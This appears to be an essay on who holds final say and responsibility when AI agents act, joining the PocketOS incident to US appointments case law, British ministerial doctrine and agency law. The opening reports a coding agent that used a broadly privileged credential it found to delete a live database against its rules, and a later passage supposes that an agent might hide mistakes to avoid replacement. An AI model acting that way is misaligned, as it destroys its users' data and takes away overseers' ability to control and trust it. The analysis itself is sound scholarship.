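Crane (2026), in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes how PocketOS, the company he founded, lost its live database on a Friday afternoon in April 2026. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* gives the date as April 24. PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent, a coding tool called Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate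 setup for testing. When it ran into a problem with a credential, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, using a different credential that it had found elsewhere and that had far wider powers than Crane realised. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane says the agent had rules against this. When he asked it for an explanation, it quoted a rule against running destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user explicitly requested them, and another against guessing. He says these rules are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's rules. Git tracks changes to code, so the first rule, read literally, did not cover deleting a volume. But its purpose of preventing unrequested destructive actions is clear enough, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. The agent also wrote that it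 had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but Crane's account of the task and the rules is enough to call the decision a violation.

In Dworkin's terms, the agent had no discretion over the live database, since nobody had given it that decision. For most of the weekend, though, the decision looked final. Crane found the mistake quickly, understood it well, and alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. But he had no power to reverse it and, as far as he could tell, no recent backup to restore. Railway kept a volume's ordinary backups inside the volume, so they seemed to have been deleted with it, and the newest backup he could use was three months old.

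On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

The database was recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement of the recovery on April 27. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage and a two-day recovery, during which PocketOS worked from the old backup. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026), explains that the company keeps off-site "disaster backups" for events such as hardware failure, whether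 or not a customer has set up backups. The recovered database apparently came from these.

### One undo window for people and programs

Until that week, Railway handled the same deletion in two ways. If a customer deleted a volume from the dashboard, the website for managing their services, Railway held the data for 48 hours, an undo window Abdelwahab had announced in an earlier post. If a program sent the request through Railway's API, Railway deleted the volume immediately. After the PocketOS incident, the company extended the 48-hour window to the API and delayed the deletion of backups as well.

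This change isolates final say about as cleanly as video replay does in baseball. Suppose an identical agent, with the same instructions and credential, sends the same request a week later. Its decision breaks the same rules and is just as bad, but the customer now has two days to reverse it. Railway did not change the agent's instructions, and the agent need not know about the new window. If PocketOS had tightened its instructions instead, an agent might have been less likely to delete the volume, but any deletion would have been as final as before.

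Abdelwahab writes that the API treated the agent's request like one from any other program, so the deletion would have been immediate even if an AI had not asked for it. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, reported deleting the wrong volume through the same interface and asked whether Railway had a copy. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. If Railway was already keeping disaster backups for every customer, that data may have been recoverable too. In that case, the decision was final only because nobody with access to the backups used them.

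The wider undo window still doesn't cover everything that destroys data. Undo windows, like Dworkin's lines of authority, differ from one class of decision to the next. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help after replacing a volume by mistake, and a forum reply explained that the 48 hours applied to volumes the customer had deleted, but not to ones they had wiped. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad had lost a business's bookings and financial records to a command inside the database, which left the volume intact. docrocket-mad asked for the same rescue as PocketOS, but a forum reply said that Railway could not roll back individual commands without backups that the customer had set up.

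### Final for whom, and when?

On that Friday, the deletion of the PocketOS database was effectively final for Crane, because he couldn't reverse it and no one would tell him that anyone else could. For Railway it was apparently never final, because the company had a copy all along, though it took days to establish that the copy would work. By contrast, Railway could do nothing for the customer who lost the bookings, but that customer had saved the database's raw files and was trying to reconstruct the data from its log of changes.

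*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* makes this relativity part of its definition, which counts an action as irreversible if the system running the agent cannot undo it by itself. It lists deleting a file from a remote store outside the system's control as irreversible, and the PocketOS deletion would qualify even though Railway later reversed it. This test is sensible for software that has to decide whether to proceed, because the software cannot count on outside help, but it is a poor test of whether the data is gone.

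People who agree on what an action does may still disagree about whether it is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 agent tools by reversibility, using a five-level scale. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had suggested, so this was not an independent check. Of the 148 resulting ratings, 75 matched the original labels and 67 put the tool in a less reversible class. The ratings and labels differed partly because of different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders would see the change.

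Whether a decision is final also changes with time. If an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening, a 48-hour recovery window closes on Sunday evening, before most offices reopen. Even within that window, reversal can do more harm as other people keep working. Friday's database lacked any bookings that rental firms entered over the weekend, so restoring it unchanged would have erased them, as happened in Waghmare and Sufi's trials. Undoing one action can also make another final. Railway warns in its documentation that restoring a backup removes any newer ones. PocketOS recovered its data, but too late for the customers who had come to collect their cars on Saturday.

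## How does a power of review make a subordinate's decision the superior's own?

Whether anyone can reverse a decision also affects who is accountable for it. American judges have had to work out how, because the Constitution allows a simpler way of appointing officials who have a superior.

Under the Appointments Clause, the President nominates officers of the United States and the Senate confirms them, but Congress may allow "inferior" officers to be appointed by the President alone, a court or the head of a department.

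Lawyers call the other officers "principal" officers, a term unrelated to the principal on whose behalf an AI agent acts. If a department head appoints someone to do work that only a principal officer may do, people can challenge that person's decisions. People who lose before a minor official therefore sometimes argue that the official was doing a principal officer's work, and the courts must decide how much supervision makes an officer inferior.

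### The Coast Guard judges

In *Edmond v. United States* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court considered six court-martial convictions that the Coast Guard's appeals court had at least partly upheld. One or both of that court's civilian judges had taken part in each case. The Secretary of Transportation had appointed them without Senate confirmation, and the convicted men argued that the judges' work was too important for inferior officers. The judges heard cases in which the sentence was death, dismissal or at least a year's confinement, and unlike most appeals judges they could weigh the evidence afresh.

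Justice Scalia, writing for the Court, agreed that the judges had significant authority but thought other inferior officers did too. An officer is inferior when Senate-confirmed officials direct and supervise the officer's work "at some level". Two authorities shared the supervision of these judges. The Judge Advocate General, the Coast Guard's chief legal officer, wrote the court's rules of procedure and could remove a judge from the court without giving a reason, but he could not reverse a decision or try to influence one. The Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, which is part of the executive branch despite its name, could reverse the judges' decisions.

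The Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces could review the Coast Guard judges' decisions only in limited ways. It had to review death sentences and any case the Judge Advocate General sent, but otherwise it chose which petitions from convicted people to take. It also would not reconsider the facts if some competent evidence supported each element of the offence. In Rosenberg's terms, the Coast Guard judges kept a limited right to be wrong about facts. Scalia did not think this made them principal officers. He thought it significant that they could not make a final decision for the government unless other executive officers permitted it.

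On this view, a higher court that could have taken a case but didn't has permitted the result, even if it never read the file, so the decision stands partly because a superior allowed it to.

The case also shows a more explicit way to make another person's act one's own. A department lawyer had originally assigned the two judges, and in January 1993 the Secretary issued a memorandum "adopting" those assignments as his own appointments. In an earlier case, the U.S. Supreme Court had overturned a conviction that the judges upheld before the memorandum, but in this one it accepted the convictions they upheld afterwards. A power of review needs no such memorandum, because the superior only has to be able to step in.

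Justice Souter agreed with the result but wrote that having a superior, though necessary, may not be enough to make someone an inferior officer. The Solicitor General, for example, works under the Attorney General but may well be a principal officer.

### The patent judges

In *United States v. Arthrex*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2021) dealt with judges whose superior could control nearly everything except their decisions. Arthrex, a medical device company, had patented a device for reattaching soft tissue to bone without tying a knot. It accused a competitor, Smith & Nephew, of infringement, which led Smith & Nephew to ask the Patent and Trademark Office to reconsider the patent. Three administrative patent judges found the patent invalid because an earlier patent application had anticipated the invention.

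The Secretary of Commerce appointed these judges, who numbered more than 200. The Office's Director, whom the Senate confirms, set their pay, chose which judges heard each case and decided whether to open a review. The Director could also write procedural rules, issue guidance and make past decisions binding on later panels. But under the statute, only the judges' board could grant a rehearing. If the judges found a patent claim invalid and no court disagreed, the Director had to issue a certificate cancelling the claim. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the chain of command therefore ran from the judges to the Director.

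The government replied that the Director could get the same result indirectly, by picking sympathetic judges or by arranging a rehearing before a panel that included himself. Roberts called this the problem rather than the solution, because a Director who got his way like this would not have to take responsibility for the outcome, and the public could not tell whom to blame. The Director could also keep a judge off future cases, but that would leave the decision already made in force.

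Arthrex appealed to the Federal Circuit, the court that hears patent appeals. Roberts held that the court's review did not count as supervision, because the patent judges were using executive power and the Federal Circuit is outside the executive branch. As with Dworkin's umpires, the decision was final relative to one authority, the Director, but another, the court, could reverse it. The court's power to correct a mistake did not make the decision the Director's.

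The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this unreviewable authority was incompatible with the judges' appointment by the Secretary. To remedy this, the Federal Circuit had removed the judges' job protection, so that the Secretary could dismiss them at will. Roberts preferred to keep the protection and stop applying the limit on rehearings to the Director, who may now review a decision and issue a different one. The justices split seven to two on the remedy, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*.

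After the Court's ruling, the judges still apply the same standards. Deciding whether an invention is new and not obvious takes as much judgment as it did before. The ruling took away only their final say within the executive branch, and baseball made the same kind of change when it introduced video replay.

A new power of review may change the result very little, as the rest of Arthrex's case shows. Arthrex did not get a new hearing before different judges, because the Supreme Court found nothing wrong with how the Secretary had appointed the first three. The case went back so that the Office's acting head could decide whether to rehear it. The Commissioner for Patents, also appointed by the Secretary, refused. In *Arthrex, Inc. v. Smith & Nephew, Inc.*, the Federal Circuit upheld both the refusal and the finding that the patent claims were invalid. The original three judges' decision therefore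 stood, though this time someone in the executive branch could have reversed it. EFF, a digital rights group, said the Supreme Court's ruling made the Director formally accountable for every such decision but might not make much practical difference.

Two justices raised objections that apply to review more generally, because a reviewer who can correct an expert's mistake can also overrule the expert for bad reasons. Justice Gorsuch agreed that the old arrangement let the Director and the President "wash their hands" of the judges' decisions, but pointed out that Congress had deliberately kept the Director out. Justice Breyer thought judges needed more independence from political officials when deciding technical questions about patents.

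### Plea offers and deadly force

Justice Clarence Thomas (2021), dissenting in *United States v. Arthrex, Inc*, thought the patent judges already had plenty of supervision. He conceded that the Director could not reverse a decision alone. But the Director could tell the judges how to apply patent law to typical facts, take a judge off a case, or call off a review before the judges ruled. The Director could also convene a special panel, normally himself and two other senior officials, to rehear a case. If one of the others resisted, he could replace that official or enlarge the panel. The Judge Advocate General in *Edmond* had much less influence over individual cases.

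This is a strong argument about who had the final say. If the Director could reliably assemble a panel that would reverse a decision, the judges' decisions were not very final for him. Roberts's answer was mainly about responsibility. An official who openly reverses a decision has to defend the new one, but he can avoid that by changing the panel instead and saying that the panel decided.

Thomas also asked whether, under the majority's principle, an ordinary prosecutor could still offer a plea deal without approval from a Senate-confirmed official, or an FBI agent could still use deadly force to subdue a suspect when lives are at risk. These acts are also in a sense final, but nobody thinks the Senate must confirm every prosecutor and FBI agent. Thomas thought the Appointments Clause makes superiors accountable for choosing bad officers, not for each decision those officers make.

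Roberts replied that many decisions by inferior officers do not bind the executive branch to act in a particular way, and that the Court was ruling only on officials who decide cases. That limits the ruling but doesn't explain why a patent should have more protection than a suspect's life. A better explanation may be that these decisions are final for different reasons. A sentence in a statute conferred finality on the patent judges' decisions by keeping the Director from reversing them, and the Court could remove that finality by refusing to enforce the sentence. The finality of the FBI agent's shot is factual. If it kills the suspect, no court can undo it, and requiring a senior official's approval first would often defeat the purpose of letting the agent shoot. The plea offer falls between the two, since a supervisor may be able to withdraw it until the defendant has pleaded guilty.

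So in practice, superiors can supervise some decisions only in the way Thomas describes, by choosing, training and instructing people beforehand and disciplining them afterwards. This can make bad decisions rarer, but it cannot reverse them.

Thomas also objected that Arthrex had never asked the Director to review the ruling, and that the Director had never tried to. If the law was defective because it stopped the Director from reviewing decisions, Thomas wrote, it had not stopped him in this case. The majority's position makes sense only if a missing power of review matters even when no one would have used it. Roberts thought it did, because the Director can disclaim a decision he had no power to reverse, but has to explain why he didn't reverse one he could have.

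### A year in which to object

In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied these ideas to a panel that does not decide cases. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force consists of 16 volunteer experts who grade preventive care, such as cancer screening and statins, by the strength of the evidence that it helps. Until 2010 its grades were only advice. Since then, most health insurers have had to cover, at no cost to the patient, anything the panel grades A or B. Braidwood, a wellness business that insures about 70 employees, challenged the requirement, arguing that the panel's members were principal officers because no one could overrule them, so their appointment by the Secretary of Health and Human Services was invalid.

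The Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Kavanaugh's reasoning depends on the interval of at least a year that the Secretary must set before a new A or B grade binds insurers. During that time the Secretary can ask the panel to reconsider. If members refuse, he can replace them, since no statute limits his power to dismiss them, and ask the new members to withdraw the recommendation.

The power to remove officers at will counted for more here than it might have in *Arthrex*, partly because of the delay. Dismissing a panel member during the year can stop a recommendation before it binds anyone, whereas dismissing a patent judge after a ruling would have left the ruling in force. The Court also said that officers who want to keep their posts tend to obey whoever can dismiss them.

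Kavanaugh found that the Secretary could also block a recommendation without dismissing anyone. The law requires insurers to cover services whose grade is "in effect", and the Secretary's general authority over the Public Health Service lets him direct that a grade not take effect. He could also issue a regulation under which no recommendation takes effect until he approves it. The government already does this with vaccines, where an expert committee's recommendations take effect only after the head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adopts them.

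Under the vaccine rule, nothing happens until an official approves, whereas the panel's recommendations ordinarily take effect unless the Secretary rejects them. The two arrangements work very differently when the official is busy or absent, but for the Court either one was enough to deny the experts the final say. The Secretary "need not review every decision" as long as he may review any of them, and Roberts had written the same about the Director in *Arthrex*.

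Braidwood pointed out that Congress had told the panel to be "independent and, to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure". Kavanaugh read "independent" as a warning against undue influence from the universities, hospitals and associations that members come from. He thought that even if the word also covered pressure from the Secretary, it would protect members only while they were forming a recommendation. On this reading, members have discretion in the sense that they use their own judgment, but not in Dworkin's second sense of having the final say, because the Secretary can review their recommendation afterwards.

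Braidwood also argued that a real superior could force the panel to make a recommendation as well as block one. Kavanaugh answered that a superior does not need that power. He added that when the panel declines to recommend a service, the government imposes nothing on anyone, because insurers can still choose whether to cover it.

### Holding a power and using it

Before the ruling, nobody seems to have treated the panel's recommendations as the Secretary's. The Congressional Research Service reported in *Supreme Court's Appointments Clause Ruling Preserves ACA Preventive-Services Coverage Requirements* (2025) that the department had generally recognised the panel's independence. It found no public report of a member ever being dismissed, and coverage requirements had generally taken effect after one year. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that heard the case before the Supreme Court,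 had concluded that the Secretary had no power to block a recommendation.

This makes the idea of permission harder to accept. If successive Secretaries could have blocked a recommendation and chose not to, it is fair to say they let it stand. But an official who doesn't know he has a power cannot consent to something by failing to use it. Similarly, a usable copy of PocketOS's deleted database existed all weekend, but Crane didn't know about it, so he was not accepting the deletion by leaving it in place.

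Even an official who knows he can review a decision may leave it alone because he agrees with it, because he thinks the experts know better, or because he never looked at it. The Court's test treats these cases alike. That is reasonable when the purpose is to make sure voters can blame someone, since they can blame an official for not looking. But because silence can have any of these causes, it is weak evidence that the decision was right.

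An unused power can still affect people who know about it. A panel member who expects the Secretary to block a recommendation may not propose it, so there will be no reversal to record. But a subordinate who has never seen a superior step in may reasonably stop expecting it.

After the Court confirmed the power, the Secretary began to use part of it. Less than two weeks after the ruling, the department called off a panel meeting planned for July 2025. According to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health* (2026), Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. named eight new members in September 2026, when the panel had not met for a year. Gleeson's *Kennedy appoints 8 new US Preventive Services Task Force members* (2026) reported that he had dismissed two of the panel's leaders nearly four months earlier. These steps changed who makes the recommendations but did not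 themselves reverse any. They still show that a power unused for years can matter, because a later official may take a different view of it.

### When the minister never sees the decision

British law can treat a subordinate's decision as the superior's regardless of review. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a company challenged the wartime requisition of its factory. An assistant secretary in the ministry had made the decision, and the company complained that the minister had never considered it. The Court of Appeal rejected the complaint. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have far more functions than they could perform in person, so officials must normally act for them. Constitutionally, the official's decision is the minister's own, and the minister must answer for it in Parliament. The minister must also answer there for giving an important matter to someone too junior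 to handle it.

Under *Carltona*, the official's decision is the minister's from the start, so it makes no difference whether the minister had a chance to step in. In *Arthrex*, by contrast, the Director could not be held responsible for the judges' rulings while he had no power to reverse them. In practice the two approaches often lead to the same result, because a British minister can usually tell officials what to do. They differ most when an official's decision takes effect before anyone senior could have known about it. *Carltona* still makes the minister responsible, whereas under the American cases responsibility depends on whether someone could have prevented the decision.

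The principle has limits. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in Northern Ireland in the 1970s, because the detention had been unlawful. A junior minister had made the detention order, and the court held that the law required the Secretary of State to consider the matter personally.

The Social Security Act 1998 also extends the idea to software, by allowing a computer to make decisions that would otherwise fall to the Secretary of State, provided that an official is responsible for its operation. It is less clear whether *Carltona* would cover software without such a statute, since Lord Greene was describing responsible officials whom a minister selects.

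### From officials to AI agents

These cases decide who may hold a constitutional office and who answers for its powers, not who is the author of an act in general. A company's liability for its AI agent depends on other law. But the judges had to think carefully about what it takes to overrule a subordinate, and some of their reasoning applies to software.

The most useful distinction here is between controlling a decision-maker and being able to reverse its decisions. A company can choose which model its agent runs on, write its instructions, limit its tasks and replace it after a mistake. The patent Director was in roughly this position before 2021, with many ways to influence the judges but no direct way to change a ruling. The company that lost 4,000 files from its shared folder had all of these powers and still could not overrule the agent. Such control is easy to mistake for review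 because it is so extensive.

*Braidwood* adds that control over the decision-maker can become a power to reverse if there is enough delay. Switching off an agent does not recall an email it has already sent. But if the company holds every outgoing email for an hour, it can stop the email by switching off the agent and clearing the queue. This power comes mostly from the delay, and the company has it even if it does not read every message. The Court was considering a panel of 16 people, so it had no reason to ask whether a company's employees could actually use such a power on thousands of messages an hour.

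Kavanaugh's point that a superior need not be able to compel a decision is less reliable for agents. He could say that the government imposes nothing when the panel stays silent, but an agent that fails to renew an insurance policy can do as much harm as one that cancels it. An employee who sees only the actions an agent proposes will not see the one it left out.

The Court's account of removal applies even less well to AI agents. The power to dismiss subordinates gives a superior influence over their decisions in advance because people usually want to keep their jobs, but it isn't safe to assume that an AI agent behaves better because its principal could replace it. An agent that did care about being replaced might have a reason to hide its mistakes.

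The remedy in *Arthrex* would not have helped the company with the shared folder either. The Court only had to stop enforcing one statutory restriction, but no rule had kept the company from overruling its agent.

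## Whose act is it when an AI agent's decision could not be reviewed?

The rules on a company's responsibility for its AI agent differ from those that govern officials. They are easier to see when the agent buys something than when it deletes a file, because someone outside the company relies on the decision to buy.

Suppose a furniture maker uses an AI agent to buy 10,000 steel hinges. Two certified suppliers, Alder and Birch, quote $10,000 and $11,000. Cobb quotes $8,000, but its certificate has expired. The agent orders from Cobb.

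The purchasing manager may have told the agent to use the cheapest certified supplier, in which case the agent misread the date on Cobb's certificate, or she may have told it to use any supplier it liked. Whichever instruction she gave, Cobb may hold new orders for a day, during which she can cancel for free, or it may start cutting the steel at once and keep the money.

| | The manager has a day to cancel | The order takes effect at once |
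|---|---|---|
| "Use the cheapest certified supplier" | Unauthorised, but she can cancel it | Unauthorised, and it stands |
| "Use any supplier you like" | Authorised, though she can change her mind | Authorised, and it stands |

Loosening the instruction raises the number of suppliers the agent may use from one to three, but removing the day to cancel does not change that number. Under the strict instruction, Alder is still the only permitted supplier, even though an order to Cobb now goes through.

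Suppose the company's auditors count the orders that broke the instruction. If the company gives up the day to cancel, the count stays the same, but more of the bad orders go through. If it changes the instruction to "any supplier you like", the count falls to zero, but the hinges are no better. The manager can then still criticize the choice of Cobb as foolish, but not as disobedient.

### Who did it, whose act it was and who answers for it

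"Whose act is it?" can mean three things. It can mean who performed the act, which here was the agent, since it picked Cobb and sent the order. It can mean whose act it counts as, and Cobb will say that the furniture maker bought the hinges. It can also mean who has to explain the order, pay for it or take the blame, which could be the manager, the company or the firm that built the agent.

The answer to whose act it is often differs from case to case, even when everyone involved is human. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, describes cases in which one person or group acts and another counts as having done it. When a corporation's lawyers file bankruptcy papers, for example, the corporation files for bankruptcy. But when a careless delivery driver runs a red light and causes damage, her employer may have to pay for it, though nobody would say that the employer ran the light.

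*Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez, 2026) builds on Ludwig's work to distinguish being the author of an act from being responsible for its consequences. An act by proxy has two parts, the principal's authorisation and the proxy's execution, and the principal is the author of the act only if the proxy stays within the power it received. An employer whose worker is negligent is responsible for the consequences but is not the author of the negligent act. Authorship also depends on how the act is described. If a company tells a spokesperson to announce a new policy and he does so in insulting language, the company announced the policy but may not be the author of the insults.

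On this account, the furniture maker is the author of an order to Cobb if it told the agent to use "any supplier you like". If it insisted on certified suppliers, it may be the author of a purchase of hinges, but not of a purchase from an uncertified supplier. Having a day to cancel the order changes neither result, because the manager set the limits of the agent's power before the agent acted.

An AI agent probably cannot be a proxy in this sense, though. Garcia-Godinez requires a proxy to act intentionally and to accept the role, and he says a dog cannot act as its owner's proxy, even though the owner may have to pay for what it destroys. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that software cannot consent to a relationship with a human. If they are right, the agent is either more like a tool, in which case the company itself bought the uncertified hinges,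 or more like the dog, in which case the company pays for a purchase it didn't make.

The law has long allowed things that are not human to own property and make contracts. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have always done so through human officeholders whom a court can question and replace. AI agents act without that legal status, and sometimes without any identifiable human in the responsible position, such as the furniture maker's purchasing manager.

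### Could the company have stopped it?

Perhaps an AI agent's decision is the company's act if the company could have stopped it. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned roughly this way about officials in *Arthrex* and *Braidwood*. A manager who had a day to cancel the order to Cobb could have stopped it, so letting it stand was her act and, through her, the company's.

But the bank could also have stopped the order by holding the payment, and we wouldn't say the bank bought the hinges. Being able to stop something seems to make a person responsible for it only if using that power is part of their job.

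The argument also has the awkward implication that the company could shed responsibility for its agent's orders by making them irrevocable. If the company gives up the day it has to cancel an order, it has less power to stop the order, so the argument makes it less responsible. A defender can reply that the company could still have stopped this order by keeping the day to cancel or by not using the agent. That is true, but it makes the company responsible for its earlier choices about the setup, which is a different argument.

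The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a well-known case of an unused power in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). Black wants Jones to do something and can make him do it, but will step in only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have avoided doing it, but Frankfurt thinks he is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black's readiness to step in had no effect on what happened.

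If the manager is in Black's position, her unused power to cancel likewise played no part in producing the order. That counts against saying that she, rather than the agent, chose Cobb. But people who blame a manager for a bad order usually blame her for letting it through, which is an omission, and the power to act seems to matter more for omissions. In *Ability and Responsibility* (1978), Peter van Inwagen describes a man who watches a robbery from his window and decides not to bother calling the police. The man doesn't know that the telephones are out of order. Van Inwagen thinks he isn't responsible for failing to call the police, since he couldn't have, though he may be responsible for not trying.

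Suppose the manager sees the order, knows that Cobb has no valid certificate, likes the price and lets the day pass without trying to cancel. Unknown to her, the cancel button was broken. She isn't responsible for failing to cancel, but she deserves about as much blame as she would if the button had worked. If the button had worked but nobody had told her that she could cancel, the order would have stood because she did nothing, and she might deserve no blame. So her power to cancel, even unused, helps to settle whether the outcome depended on her, while how much to blame her depends partly on what she knew and wanted.

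Frankfurt's conclusion also weakens the manager's likely excuse that she could not have stopped an order that took effect at once. Frankfurt held that being unable to do otherwise excuses people only if it is the sole reason they did what they did. By the same logic, lacking a day to cancel the order is a poor excuse for a manager who would have let it through anyway. If she had a day to cancel each of the last 300 orders and never cancelled one, that is some evidence that she would not have cancelled this one either.

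### What a grant of the last word covers

Another argument is that the company is responsible for what follows from giving the agent final authority. Unlike the argument from the power to stop, it applies most clearly when nobody can cancel the agent's decision.

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, supports part of it. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of the common law that American courts often follow, an agent has actual authority to do something if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wants her to do it. Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who at 3 p.m. hands an assistant an urgent document that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The assistant pays $150 for a courier when others charge $100 and $75. She probably had authority to do so, because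 the boss stressed the urgency and said nothing about cost. They add that a principal who grants wide discretion may later regret it but is still bound by the agent's reasonable acts.

So the furniture maker who said "any supplier you like" can hardly complain about which supplier the agent chose, but could still object to hinges at $40 each, because the instruction left the usual limits on price in place.

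The strict instruction is a harder case. By giving up the day to cancel, the company gave the agent the final say on which suppliers are certified, but not permission to use an uncertified one. People who agree to arbitration take a similar risk. They accept that they may have to live with the arbitrator's factual mistakes, but they haven't asked her to make any. Accepting this risk makes it fair for the company to bear the cost of the agent's mistake. It is not evidence that the company chose uncertified hinges, which could matter if a chair collapses and a court asks what the company knew.

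The grant also has limits. If the agent had bought a delivery van, it would have decided a question that nobody gave it, as the agent at PocketOS did. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* that an agent's ability to delete files does not give it permission to delete them, and that exceeding authority is a failure even when it does no harm. In their example, a user asks an agent only to suggest which emails to delete, but the agent deletes some itself. The deleted emails are worthless promotions, but the agent still overstepped. In the same way, the order to Cobb would be a breach even if Cobb's hinges proved stronger than Alder's.

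Cobb's position depends on another doctrine, apparent authority. Someone has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes that she may act for the principal, and the belief is traceable to something the principal conveyed. If the furniture maker had told its suppliers to treat the agent's orders as its own, a private rule about certificates would not free it from the contract unless Cobb knew about the rule. A principal can therefore be bound by an act that it forbade. Desai and Riedl explain that courts protect outsiders in this way because principals could otherwise keep the profitable deals their agents made and disown the rest, and nobody would dare to deal with an agent.

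### When silence counts as acceptance

The remaining argument is that a manager who could have cancelled the order and said nothing has accepted it. Agency law has a doctrine for this, called ratification. A principal who ratifies an unauthorised act gives it the same effect as if the agent had acted with actual authority.

Courts are fairly strict about what counts as ratification. DeMott, who was the Restatement's lead drafter, explains in *Ratification* that the principal must know all the material facts and must consent to something specific. In one of her examples, a lawyer settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that protects lawyers' clients. The other side's insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping this money, but a Colorado court held that this was not clear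 without looking further into the facts.

According to DeMott, silence alone is not consent, even from a principal who knows all the facts. But a court may infer consent if past dealings gave the principal reason to know that the other side would take silence as consent, or if the principal keeps the benefit of the deal. In *Khaghan v Mehdizadeh*, a New York case, a trustee texted "great news on the sale" and "Mazel Tov", accepted the proceeds and raised no objection, which together were enough to ratify the sale.

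Suppose the furniture maker's agent emails the manager: "10,000 hinges ordered from Cobb, $8,000." She does nothing that day. That probably isn't ratification, because the email left out the most important fact, that the certificate had expired. If the email had included this, and she had let several such orders stand before, Cobb would have a much better case.

A manager who never opens these emails seems even safer, which is uncomfortable. Courts limit this protection by asking whether the principal ignored a warning. In *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018), the Ninth Circuit considered a marketing company, Click Media, whose contractor had sent illegal text messages advertising loans. The contract allowed marketing by text and required the contractor to obey the law. The court held that Click Media had not ratified the messages by taking the benefit of them, because it did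 not know they were illegal and had no reason to investigate. Marketing by text was common and not a warning sign. The court contrasted this with a principal who knows that someone has removed a chandelier from an old building and approves its purchase without inspecting it, and so takes the risk that it needs expensive rewiring.

The Ninth Circuit's own model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, seems stricter because it requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" made with complete knowledge. Under either version, a manager who skims 400 routine emails a day ratifies very little. But she could have stopped every one of those orders, so the argument from the power to stop and the argument from silence lead to opposite conclusions about her.

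A company can also ratify an order that it has no power to cancel. If Cobb cuts the steel at once and the hinges arrive, the furniture maker may adopt the purchase by fitting them to its chairs. Keeping the goods is weaker evidence of consent here, because the company might otherwise have to stop production. DeMott recognises that a principal may ratify just to avoid a greater loss, and says the doctrine therefore tends to soften the effect of ratification on the principal's relationship with its agent. A company could thus owe Cobb the money and still have a complaint about the order.

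Ratification can be unfair to the outsider as well. DeMott compares it to a financial option. If the order did not bind the furniture maker, the company could watch the price of steel for a month, then adopt the contract if prices rose and repudiate it if they fell, while Cobb turned other customers away. One limit, which appears in California's jury instruction (Justia, *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*), is that a principal cannot accept only the benefits of a transaction. A one-day deadline for cancelling would also leave little time to speculate.

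### Contracts that no human reviewed

Agency law assumes two people, one of whom may exceed her authority. American contract law usually treats software more simply. Forty-nine of the 50 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses "independently to initiate an action" or to respond to one.

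Section 14, which West Virginia enacted as *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*, lets the parties' electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The same rule applies to a contract between an electronic agent and a person. If Cobb also sells through software, the two programs can therefore make a deal without anyone at either company knowing about it.

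The drafters' comments explain that this can be a contract even though no one intended it, because the required intention comes from programming the machine and putting it to use. They describe an electronic agent as a tool, and whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. This resembles the argument from granting final authority, because the company committed itself when it set the agent going. The company also has nothing to ratify, since the order was its own from the start.

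However, the section provides only that a contract "may" be formed without review. Other law still determines whether there was a contract and what its terms are. The furniture maker can't use the absence of a reviewer as a defence, but it keeps its other defences, such as a mistake that Cobb knew about. The Act also applies only to transactions between two or more parties, so it doesn't cover an agent that deletes its own company's files.

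The answer is less clear when the agent disobeys. The drafters assumed that a program could act only within preset limits, as when it orders more stock because supplies are low. They foresaw that software might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left the courts to adapt the definition. An agent that misreads a certificate and breaks a plain instruction is closer to the autonomous case. A court could still call it the company's tool, as it would a faulty stock program that ordered ten times too much.

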